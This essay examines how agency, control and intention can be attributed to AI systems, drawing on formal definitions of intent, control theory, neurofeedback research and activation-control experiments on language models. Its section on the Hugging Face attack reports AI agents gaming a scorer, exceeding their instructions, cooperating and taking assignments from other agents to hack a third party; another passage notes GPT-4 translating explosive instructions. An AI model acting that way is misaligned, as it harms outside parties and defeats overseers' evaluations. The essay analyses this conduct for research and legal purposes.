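These methods all require someone to choose what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it observes. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame:

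- Boundary: someone using a stick may or may not include the stick. The boundary of a learning program could take in its random-number generator or only the last layers of its network.
- Source of action: the answer depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- Goal: even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° seems to have the goal of setting it to 20°, so we need some way to exclude trivial goals.
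- Adaptation: a fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always responds in the same way to the same input. Observers can disagree about whether that is adaptation.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a model includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. Their procedure will identify the blueprint as a decision that aims at correct readings. If we leave out the blueprint, it will identify the thermometer as the decision instead. This is less absurd than it sounds, because somebody did decide to build that kind of thermometer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the thermometer made the decision.

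The number of agents identified in a system also depends on how detailed the model of it is. In some learning programs, a component called the actor picks actions and another called the critic estimates how good they are. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not offer a formal proof. They are right that we have to choose a frame, but they call the choice "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Speed is also relative to a frame, but for a speed limit the relevant frame is the road. Similarly, when we ask whether a robot controls its arm, we have already chosen much of the frame, with the robot as the system and the arm's movements as its possible actions. We still have to choose a period in which the robot could adapt without help from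 its engineers, and then an experiment can show whether it does. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines agents relative to choices about what to observe and over what period, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead locates agency in causes inside the system. It holds that an action must begin within the agent, because explaining it by something external leads to an endless series of further agents. This may help explain where an action comes from, but an internal origin is not enough for control, since a heartbeat also has one.

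### From the agent to its internal processes

Kenton's test is usually used to tell agents from other systems, but it works on variables, so we can also apply it to one function at a time. If raising a hand came to mean "no", a committee member who wanted to vote "yes" would keep her hand down. Her stomach would keep digesting her lunch no matter what digestion came to mean. The test gives the right answers for the arm and the stomach, as long as we count only adaptation that happens during the meeting.

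Whether a language model's activations count as decisions depends on the timescale we consider. Training adjusts a network's weights according to how well its outputs turn out, so it shapes the activations by their effects. If we include training, a great many activations might count as decisions, just as digestion might if we included evolution. To test what the model itself controls, an experimenter has to keep the weights fixed and change what an activation brings about. For example, she could tell the model that an instrument is reading one of its activations and that a high reading will help with its task. If the activation rises then, but not when the model is told that a high reading will achieve nothing, that is evidence of control. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend their measure to goals defined over a network's internal states, but left this to future work.

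Passing such a test would still not show that the activation was under intentional control. Within weeks, the immune system adapts to the effects of what it produces by making more of the antibodies that bind well to a germ, but nobody makes antibodies on purpose. A process inside an agent can adapt without depending on what the agent wants or believes, so the experimenter also has to check that the activation changes with the model's aims.

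The test also doesn't separate direct from indirect control. If someone offered a woman money to raise her heart rate, she could run up the stairs. She would stop if the offer lapsed, so her heart rate would depend on what raising it earned her. Her heart rate would therefore pass the test as well as her arm does, although she controls it only indirectly.

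## Which effects an artificial agent intends

An agent can control an action without intending everything the action brings about. Michael Bratman's standard example is a pair of bomber pilots. Both want to win a war, and both know that their bombs will kill the children in a school. The terror bomber aims at the school because he expects the deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber aims at a munitions factory next door and accepts the children's deaths as a side effect. They control their planes equally well and may kill the same number of children, but only the terror bomber intends the deaths, because they are his means of forcing a surrender. An agent intends an effect if it chose the action in order to bring that effect about, either as an end or as a means to an end.

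We can tell the pilots apart by asking what each would do if the children were certain to die anyway, perhaps in a flood. The terror bomber could stay at home, because the deaths he needs would happen without him, but the strategic bomber would still have to fly to destroy the factory.

### If the effect would happen anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines which effects an agent intends. It assumes that the agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had that effect been guaranteed whatever it did.

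Suppose a self-driving van can either deliver a parcel across town or stay in its garage. Delivery adds 10 to an option's value, driving subtracts 3, and the noise of driving subtracts another 1. If one of the effects of driving were guaranteed whichever option the van chose, the value of staying would change, but the value of driving would not, because driving already has that effect.

| Guaranteed effect | Value of driving | Value of staying | What the van does |
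|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | 0 | Drives |
| Delivery | 6 | 10 | Stays |
| Noise | 6 | −1 | Drives |
| Delivery and noise | 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Stays |

A self-driving van that delivers a parcel intends the delivery, because it would not have made the trip if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. It does not intend the noise it makes on the way, since it would still have driven if the street were going to be just as noisy without it.

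The last row shows why the definition needs a further condition. The van also stays if both effects are guaranteed, which might suggest that it intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count a set of effects only if no smaller set would have changed the agent's choice. Guaranteeing the delivery is enough by itself, so the noise drops out. In symbols, an agent that does *a* intends to affect the set *E* if

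U(*a*) ≤ U(*a′*, with *E* as *a* would have left it)

and this is not true of any smaller part of *E*. U is expected utility and *a′* is the best alternative. For delivery, the condition is 6 ≤ 10, which is true. For noise, it is 6 ≤ −1, which is false.

What an agent intends can depend on which alternatives we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but if the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her. This seems right, because "Why did he take a job?" and "Why did he take that job?" are different questions. Similarly, anyone who asks what an assistant intended by deleting a file should say whether the alternative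 was to leave the file alone or to move it to an archive.

The definition also presupposes that the agent had a choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber did not let go intentionally, because once he was unnerved he had no other action available. This is right, but the definition doesn't specify which actions were available, so we have to settle what an agent controls before we can ask what it meant to achieve.

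### Several reasons for one action

Suppose the van now carries two parcels, each worth 10, and the costs are the same as before. Driving yields 16. If one parcel would arrive anyway, whichever it is, staying yields only 10, so the van still drives. If we guaranteed effects only one at a time, we would conclude that the van did not intend to deliver either parcel.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this problem by considering sets of effects. If both parcels would arrive anyway, staying yields 20 and the van stays. If only one would arrive anyway, the van still goes, so it intended both deliveries. In their own example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people he wants dead are having lunch, and he would have planted it to kill either one alone.

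The definition also has trouble with chains of effects. A student assigns studying a value of −1, but it will get her good grades, worth 10, and the grades will get her a job, worth another 10. Intuitively, she intends to get both. Guaranteeing the grades would also guarantee the job, so that alone would make her stop studying. Guaranteeing only the job would not, since she would still want the grades. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job, just as it excluded the noise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. Guaranteeing both that feeling and the job, without the grades, would make her stop studying, but guaranteeing only one of them would not. The definition then implies that she intends to get the job, so the result depends on which variables the model includes.

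The choice of variables matters even more in one version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. (The terror bomber might similarly say that he only needed the enemy to believe the children were dead.) If the model has one variable for both, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. So the right variables seem to be the ones that match the distinctions the agent itself makes, and researchers would have to find out what those are for a machine.

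### When nobody knows the agent's utilities

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and make it easier to test. The earlier definition held that an agent intends the best of the outcomes it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that outcome. In their example, an algorithm that recommends videos benefits when the user keeps watching, and benefits most when she falls asleep with the app on, which it cannot bring about. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when she falls asleep. Under the revised definition, it intends her to watch only in circumstances where its choice of video determines whether she does.

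The revised definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if the effect lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values. An instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence something because doing so helps the agent reach its objective, also requires such a path. But an effect can lie on such a path without being intended. The van's noise does, since driving causes it and it lowers the van's utility.

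Nobody can directly observe the utilities of a trained AI system, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an effect, and if the system then acts differently, she counts the effect as intended. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, whatever the experimenter changes, and picks the action in question only when it is strictly better than the alternative, conditions that real systems do not reliably meet.

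Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to programs that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the program kept running to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another program had trained with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

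They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

- A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help.
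- Under instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned bananas, but not when he mentioned apples.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused.

By the behavioural test, GPT-4 in the last case intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings of the result. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. On the second reading, they say, teaching the user may still have been intentional.

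The added sentence did more than guarantee an effect, so a better experiment would name the explosive in both prompts and change only whether the user already knew how to make it. The heart attack test needs a similar control, in which an ambulance is coming in one prompt and nobody has called one in the other. Ward and colleagues present these exchanges as demonstrations. Showing that a model's answers depend on whether the effect is guaranteed, and not on the phrasing, would take many repetitions with varied wording.

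When an observer doesn't know the system's utilities, it is also harder to identify its reasons if it has more than one. An observer who knows about only one of the van's two parcels will guarantee its delivery, see the van leave anyway and wrongly conclude that the van did not intend to deliver it. Testing every combination of effects is slow, since even ten possible effects give 1,023 combinations. A quicker method is to guarantee every effect she can think of, check that the van stays, and then withdraw the guarantees one at a time. If the van leaves when she withdraws one, she restores that guarantee. In the example, she would end up guaranteeing the two deliveries but not the noise. If the van leaves even when she has guaranteed every effect on her list, it has a reason she has not thought of.

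A more recent experiment blocked the agent's way to its goal instead of guaranteeing the goal. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, asked an AI agent to build a working server program with authentication, and sabotaged the work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. When the sabotage was most severe, it succeeded most often, and it abandoned its usual tools for something quite different, such as another programming language.

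This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour was organised around the server, since a reflex would not find new means to the same end. But an agent that kept building whether or not anyone needed the server would also have persisted. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to give the agent a working server and see whether it stopped building.

### Intent attributed by law

Courts often treat more effects as intended than these tests would. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what a person wanted as an end or a means, from oblique intent, which also covers side effects that the person foresaw as almost certain. Ward and colleagues aim to capture only direct intent. In an example they take from Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent for algorithms, somebody who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends to kill the people on board, even if he would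 be glad if they survived. In American tort law, as Gervais and Nay explain, a court may find intent where the defendant was substantially certain that harm would follow. The *Model Penal Code* draws a similar line between purpose and knowledge, and ranks recklessness and negligence below both.

Direct and oblique intent require different evidence. To tell whether the van directly intended the noise, we need to know whether it would have stayed if the street had been noisy anyway. To tell whether it obliquely intended the noise, we need to know whether it expected to make any. An experimenter could look for that expectation in the van's plans or ask the van to predict the effects of driving.

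An agent can also deserve blame for an effect that it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more likely the action made the effect than some alternative would have. They reduce the score if the alternative would have burdened the agent more. A human driver in the van's place would make the noise certain by leaving, while staying would have prevented it with less effort. She would therefore get the maximum score of 1 for the noise, although she did not intend it.

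Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and does not simply report what goes on in somebody's mind. In one well-known case, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke. The court held him to the sale, because what mattered was what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think courts could treat what an AI system does as intentional in the same way, for a particular legal purpose, and propose five factors for deciding when to do so:

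- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's conduct goes beyond what people told it to do.
- Goal persistence: whether the system adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its designers made it likely to win people's trust or affection.
- Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it works in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

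Only the first two resemble evidence about what the system was trying to do. The others are mostly reasons for holding somebody to account. If a system is so opaque that nobody can explain its behaviour, a researcher has less reason to be confident about its intentions, but a court has more reason to stop requiring proof of what some human specifically intended. Moving a chatbot from a games company to a hospital could change how a court treats its answers without changing what the chatbot aims at.

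Gervais and Nay see this as a strength because they want the threshold to vary, so that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. They would also leave responsibility with the people and companies behind the system, so the system would not become a legal person. A law firm notes on Mondaq that no recognised legal test yet includes the five factors. It adds that a California statute already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

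### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program would decide whether they had passed, not to steal the answers.

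METR bases this on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought. The agents wrote a great deal about how to get a pass from the scorer. Their situation was also close to the experiment that Ward and colleagues describe. Well before the attack, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They attacked even though a stolen answer key would have given them little they didn't already have.

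The agents did not think the answers would be enough, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and fail anyone who had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Their mistake explains why they went on, and a guarantee is evidence about an agent's intentions only if the agent believes it.

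Other evidence is weaker. The agents worked less on the attack after it had revealed nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if they were attacking to learn about it. But many of their runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced activity anyway. OpenAI had also deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not question it or test whether it would still attack after learning how the scorer worked.

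METR also left much of the transcript reading to AI agents, which it found unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining attackers. METR warns that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have described that agent's reasoning too charitably. The finding about motive is therefore plausible but provisional.

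It may not be true of every agent either. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. Some received assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. An agent that attacked because another told it to might have carried on even if the whole group had already known how the scorer worked.

If METR is right, the agents directly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, as a means of finding out about the scorer. Harm to the company looks more like a side effect, since nothing in METR's account suggests that they would have stopped if the company had been certain to suffer the same harm anyway. Any harm they were almost certain of would meet the standard for oblique intent.

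Of Gervais and Nay's factors, autonomy and persistence are strongly present. The agents' instructions restricted them to one intended weakness in the software they had been given, yet hundreds of them cooperated for days on getting around the scorer. Reliance is barely relevant. The evidence on opacity is mixed, because investigators had the agents' reasoning but too much of it to read. The context was a test of hacking ability, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that detect hacking. A court that accepted these factors could treat the attack as intentional and hold OpenAI responsible.

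All five factors would be the same if the agents had wanted the answers instead. The motive matters more for prevention. If METR is right, storing the answers elsewhere would not have stopped the attack, but telling the agents how the scorer really worked might have. They would probably then have cheated on the test without attacking Hugging Face.

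## What makes a function directly controllable

Tests of what an agent intended assume that it could affect the outcome in the first place. For a system to control one of its functions, three things must be in place:

- A path: the system's choices must be able to change the function.
- Information: the system must be able to tell what state the function is in, or at least predict it.
- An aim: something the system wants must set the target.

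A woman adjusting a shower can control the water temperature because the tap changes it, she can feel how hot the water is, and she wants it warm. If the tap were disconnected, turning it would do nothing. If her hand were numb, she might scald herself. If she didn't care about the temperature, she wouldn't be trying to set it, even if she turned the tap.

The information doesn't have to arrive continuously. A cook who knows her oven can set the dial and walk away, though she can't correct the temperature if somebody leaves the door open.

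### Kalman's test

Control engineers define the first requirement exactly. They describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that sums up everything about its past that matters for its future. The system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, defines a system as not completely controllable if we can divide its variables into two groups so that neither the inputs nor the first group has any effect on the second.

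Suppose a heater warms a hall, and a shed stands next door. Let x₁ and x₂ be how many degrees warmer the hall and the shed are than the air outside, and let u be the heater's output. The temperatures change at these rates:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u  and  dx₂/dt = −2x₂

Both buildings lose heat, but the heater affects only the hall. Engineers write this as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where

A = [[−1, 0], [0, −2]]  and  B = (1, 0)

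A describes how the variables affect themselves and one another, and B describes what the input affects immediately. If the shed starts 8 degrees warmer than the air outside, after one unit of time it will be about 1 degree warmer than the air outside, whatever anyone does with the heater.

Kalman's test puts B and AB side by side in a matrix and finds its rank, the number of columns that are not combinations of earlier columns. With n variables, the columns continue up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. The rank is the number of variables that the inputs can control independently. Here AB = (−1, 0), which is −1 times B, so the rank is 1 and the inputs cannot control the shed.

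Now suppose that a duct carries warm air from the hall to the shed, so that

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂  and  A = [[−1, 0], [1, −2]]

AB is now (−1, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2. The heater can control the shed's temperature, but only by warming the hall. The second number in B is still 0 because the heater has no immediate effect on the shed. The 1 in AB represents its effect through the hall.

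With indirect control of this kind, an agent can't maintain the result without also maintaining what produces it. To keep the shed 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, the engineer has to keep the hall 10 degrees warmer. If the heater could also cool, she could briefly have the shed 5 degrees warmer than the outside air and the hall at the same temperature as that air, but she could not keep them there. Similarly, a woman who raises her heart rate by climbing stairs can't keep it high that way while resting her legs.

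We can tell whether control is direct from B, not from the rank, but B depends on how we describe the system. If we used the hall's temperature and the average of the two temperatures as our variables, the heater would affect both immediately. The rank would still be 2, because controllability doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as Kalman points out. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle the old question of whether people move their arms directly or by contracting their muscles. To answer it, we have to decide which variables to count as functions.

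An input can affect every variable in a system without being able to control each one separately. In one of Kalman's examples, a voltage source drives a circuit with a coil and a capacitor. The voltage adds equally to the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor, so it can push both up or down together but can never change the difference between them. Similarly, many people cannot bend their little finger without also bending the finger next to it.

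The circuit also shows that we may be able to control a quantity without being able to infer it, and vice versa. The voltage can change the sum of the flux and the charge, but someone who measures the current can work out only their difference, which the voltage can't change. Kalman proved that comparing a linear system's inputs with its outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Brains and neural networks are not linear, so neither this result nor the rank test applies to them directly. But Kalman's result is a reason to expect that someone who studies only a language model's prompts and answers will miss some of what goes on inside it.

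### Why controllability is not intention

Kalman's test shows what the inputs could do, but not who chooses them or why. A function can therefore pass the test without being controllable by the person it belongs to. A doctor can control a patient's heart rate with a pacemaker, and anyone with a lamp can control the size of somebody else's pupils.

For control to be intentional, a system needs information and a target, and the target has to follow what the system wants. Body temperature control meets only the first two conditions. The brain detects changes in temperature and corrects them by making the body sweat or shiver, but a person who wants a fever can't raise the target temperature just by wanting to.

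### Learning to control the body

People often have a way to influence a function and a reason to change it, but can't tell how well they are doing. Biofeedback gives them a live reading of it. In *Learned Cardiac Control with Heart Rate Biofeedback Transfers to Emotional Reactions* (Peira, Pourtois and Fredrikson, 2013), participants learned to lower their heart rates using such a reading, then looked at disturbing pictures without it. Those who had learned the skill best were best at limiting their hearts' reactions to the pictures. This is better evidence of control than success during training, because the participants could use the skill in a new situation and without the display.

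Changing one's heart rate on purpose doesn't show that the control was direct, since people can slow their hearts by breathing slowly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Neal Miller tried to exclude this possibility by paralysing rats and rewarding them for changes in heart rate. He reported that the rats learned to make these changes without using their skeletal muscles, but later attempts to repeat the result failed. *Polyvagal theory* treats Miller's work as an example of what went wrong when researchers had no account of the nerves involved.

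People can partly control even their immune system. *Voluntary activation of the sympathetic nervous system* describes an experiment in which twelve healthy men trained for ten days in meditation, breathing exercises and exposure to cold, while twelve others had no training. All then received an injection of a bacterial toxin that causes fever and flu-like symptoms. The trained men, who practised their techniques during the experiment, had more adrenaline in their blood, lower levels of several substances that promote inflammation, and milder symptoms than the untrained men.

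Their control was clearly indirect, because they changed their adrenaline by changing their breathing. They also could not sense the level of any of these substances, so they could follow a procedure that pushed the levels in a known direction, but could not aim for a particular level or notice if they had overshot it.

Neurofeedback does the same for brain activity, and researchers have since adapted it to language models. In *Voluntary control of intracortical oscillations for reconfiguration of network activity*, Corlier, Valderrama and colleagues (2016) report that seven patients with electrodes inside their brains learned to produce rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second. *Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback* describes another experiment, in which epilepsy patients learned to control the firing of single neurons, and proposes a stricter test. The experimenter would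 pick one of 64 electrodes at random, and the patient would try to activate the brain at that spot. Guessing would succeed about once in 64 attempts, so the success rate would measure how precise the patient's control was.

*An Integrative Model for the Effectiveness of Biofeedback Interventions for Anxiety Regulation* stresses that, besides a display, people need rewards while they try to change, such as a pleasant tone whenever the signal moves the right way. But rewards can also shape a response that nobody is producing on purpose, which makes the results harder to interpret. An experimenter could check whether the response is intentional by changing the instructions without changing the rewards. If participants who learned to raise the signal can also lower it when asked, their aims are controlling it.

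### The dispute over placebo effects

Sceptics doubt that neurofeedback teaches people to control their brain activity or benefits them. *The Current Evidence Levels for Biofeedback and Neurofeedback Interventions in Treating Depression* cites Thibault and colleagues, who found that the most rigorous studies of brain-wave feedback did not show it to be better than a sham version. It also cites a review of trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which found no evidence that participants had learned to regulate themselves.

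A recent trial suggests that sceptics are right to doubt the benefits of neurofeedback but too pessimistic about whether people can learn to control their brain activity. *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 children with ADHD, aged 6 to 12. Each child had eight one-hour sessions over four weeks, watching an animated aeroplane. For 26 of them, the plane moved forward when one band of their brain waves became stronger relative to slower ones. For the other 22, a recording of another child's brain activity controlled the plane.

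| Result | Real feedback | Sham feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Children whose signal was higher in the last session than in the first | 21 of 26 (81%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Average rise in the signal during a training run | 26% | 6% |
| Change in symptoms, rated by parents on a scale from −3 to +3 | −0.44 | −0.42 |

The standard for learning was low, since a signal that drifted at random would be higher in the last session about half the time. But 81% is well above half, and the sham group did no better than chance. Symptoms improved equally in both groups, perhaps because parents expected an improvement, or because all the children practised sitting still and received encouragement. Real feedback was associated with faster responses on two other tests, but those were among many secondary measures. With so few children, the trial could have missed a moderate effect on symptoms.

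Other research shows the same weakness in the medical claims. *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that the benefits for ADHD are no longer statistically significant when the people rating symptoms probably don't know who had the real treatment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* pooled eight trials on post-traumatic stress disorder, with 248 participants in total. Brain-wave feedback had a moderate effect compared with passive controls, but the results were inconclusive compared with active treatments.

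Changes in the brain signal are better evidence of control than changes in symptoms, but the evidence on the signal is mixed. In *Effects of virtual reality-based feedback on neurofeedback training performance*, it made no difference whether participants saw their own brain activity or somebody else's. Motivation, mood or confidence might raise a signal regardless of what the display shows. *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions* counts 53 published studies of neurofeedback with brain scanners that had no proper control group, so those studies cannot rule out this explanation.

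Some researchers object that sham feedback is a poor comparison. *Personalized at-home neurofeedback compared with long-acting methylphenidate* argues that participants are likely to detect it, and that people who keep failing to move the signal may become discouraged. But a discouraged sham group should make real feedback look better, so discouragement can't explain why the two so often do equally well. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, caregivers guessed the child's group correctly only 56% of the time. Careful designs can also find effects specific to real feedback. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* reports a double-blind study in which healthy people began movements sooner when they suppressed brief bursts of a brain rhythm.

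Many people can therefore plausibly learn to shift some brain signals. It is less certain that they control those signals in the full sense. The children with ADHD were trying to move a plane, and the trial rewarded them only for raising the signal. It didn't test whether they could lower the signal on request or raise it without the plane. Alston would want evidence that they could both raise the signal and refrain from raising it.

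### How practice makes an act automatic

Functions can also move from deliberate control to running by themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider distinguished controlled from automatic processing. Controlled processing is slow and takes attention, but people can redirect it easily. Automatic processing is fast and takes little attention, but it tends to start whenever its trigger appears, even when the person doesn't want it to.

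In a series of experiments, volunteers searched displays for certain characters. When the targets were always the same characters, volunteers with long practice found them almost as quickly in a crowded display as in a sparse one. When a target in one round could be a distraction in the next, they had to keep searching item by item, however much they practised. So repetition made the search automatic only when the same character always called for the same response. The experimenters then swapped the practised targets with the distractions. The volunteers did worse than when they had started, and took thousands of rounds to recover.

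An automatic act can still be voluntary. A driver who changes gear without thinking will still stop the movement if the lever sticks. Reading is harder to stop, and most adults who see a familiar word will read it even if they are trying to attend only to the colour of the ink. The two cases differ in whether the person's aims can prevent the process once its trigger appears.

Practice can also extend direct control. A learner has to press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch, so she changes gear by doing other things. An experienced driver can follow the command "change gear" directly, and may drive worse if she starts thinking about her left foot. If basic actions are the simplest commands a person can follow, practice has made the whole gear change basic but somewhat reduced her control over its parts.

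### Monitoring and control of thought

People can control some of their own thinking too. In the standard account, from 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into an object level, where a person remembers or solves problems, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information passes up to the meta level, and in control, instructions pass down. For example, a student learning French words judges how well she knows each word and spends more time on the ones she finds difficult.

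Monitoring and control can each fail without the other. A man with a name on the tip of his tongue may be sure he knows it but unable to say it. A student may be able to keep repeating a word but have no idea whether this is helping. Her monitoring can also be wrong. If she has just read a list of words several times, they may feel so familiar that she stops studying too soon. She has full control over when to stop, but she uses it badly because her model of her own memory is mistaken.

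A machine therefore needs separate tests for monitoring its internal states and for changing them. If it accurately reports a state, that is evidence of monitoring, but it might still be unable to change that state. It might also be able to change a state on request without being able to tell whether it has succeeded.

### Readings that a machine uses and readings it only logs

Most machines measure many of their own internal quantities, such as temperature and battery charge. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes measurements that directly influence a machine's control of itself from "passive telemetry", which does not. Measurements that influence control resemble interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal condition. For example, a delivery robot's battery reading is passive telemetry if the robot only records it for engineers, but it is part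 of the robot's control if a low reading makes the robot return to its charger.

Candia-Rivera sets three conditions for an internal variable to count as interoceptive. It must represent the machine's condition relative to the limits within which the machine can keep working. It must influence which actions the machine chooses. And it must take part in regulation over several timescales, from immediate correction to anticipating future needs. One way to meet the second condition is to subtract a cost from the reward for the task:

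reward = task reward − λ × Σ ρᵢΦᵢ

Φᵢ is the penalty for variable i when it is outside its preferred range, ρᵢ is that variable's importance, and λ is the weight of these penalties relative to the task. Suppose a robot's battery should stay above 20%, with a penalty of 1 for each percentage point below that, and that ρ and λ are both 1. A delivery is worth 5 but would leave the battery at 12%. After the penalty of 8, the delivery's value is 5 − 8 = −3, while going to the charger is worth 0, so the robot recharges. If λ were 0, the robot would still measure its battery but would make the delivery.

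Candia-Rivera suggests that this kind of formula may keep success at a task from making up for serious internal trouble. The subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that, since the robot would still go if the delivery were worth 12. The full design therefore needs its other component, which gives the machine's stability priority over everything else. The design is still a proposal, and its predictions have yet to be tested. One suggested experiment would compare the full system with machines that monitor the same variables but don't connect them to the rest of their control.

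In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) similarly proposed an agent whose primary source of reward is keeping its internal variables within bounds. They compare such an agent to an animal that stops exploring and looks for food when its blood sugar drops.

A variable can influence a machine's choices without being under its control. A robot might walk more slowly because it detects wear in a joint, though it has no way to repair the joint. Its battery charge also affects what it does, but what it does affects the charge in turn. The robot then has a way to influence the charge, information about it and a target level for it, but that target may be fixed, like our normal body temperature.

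To test whether the robot controls its charge intentionally, an experimenter could give it a good reason to let the battery run down. For example, she could tell it that a patient urgently needs the medicine it is carrying, and that a technician will be waiting at the hospital with a fresh battery. If it keeps going below 20% in this case, but turns back when no technician is waiting, its target charge depends on what it wants and believes. If it always turns back at 20%, its control over its battery is more like our control over sweating.

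## Experiments on whether language models control their internal states

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can control their own activations by asking them to change those activations while keeping the text they write the same. In most models, the activations change as requested if the request names a topic in plain words. If the model has only a score to guide it, the activations rarely change as requested, and then only slightly.

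### Finding a concept inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token.

To find the pattern that stands for bread, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, give a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the list at the last token of the prompt. They do the same with 99 unrelated words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtract the average of those lists:

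v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Here h is the list at one layer. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, so v mostly reflects bread. Researchers call v a concept vector.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (5, 7) for bread and an average of (2, 3) for the other words. The concept vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Kowalski and colleagues measure how strongly the model represents bread while it writes a later token by calculating how far that token's list extends in the direction of the concept vector. For a list of (5, 0), this projection is (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 3. Other researchers use the cosine, which also divides by the length of the token's own vector, also 5 here, and gives 3/5 = 0.6. If the token's list were (10, 0) instead, the projection would double to 6 but the cosine would stay at 0.6.

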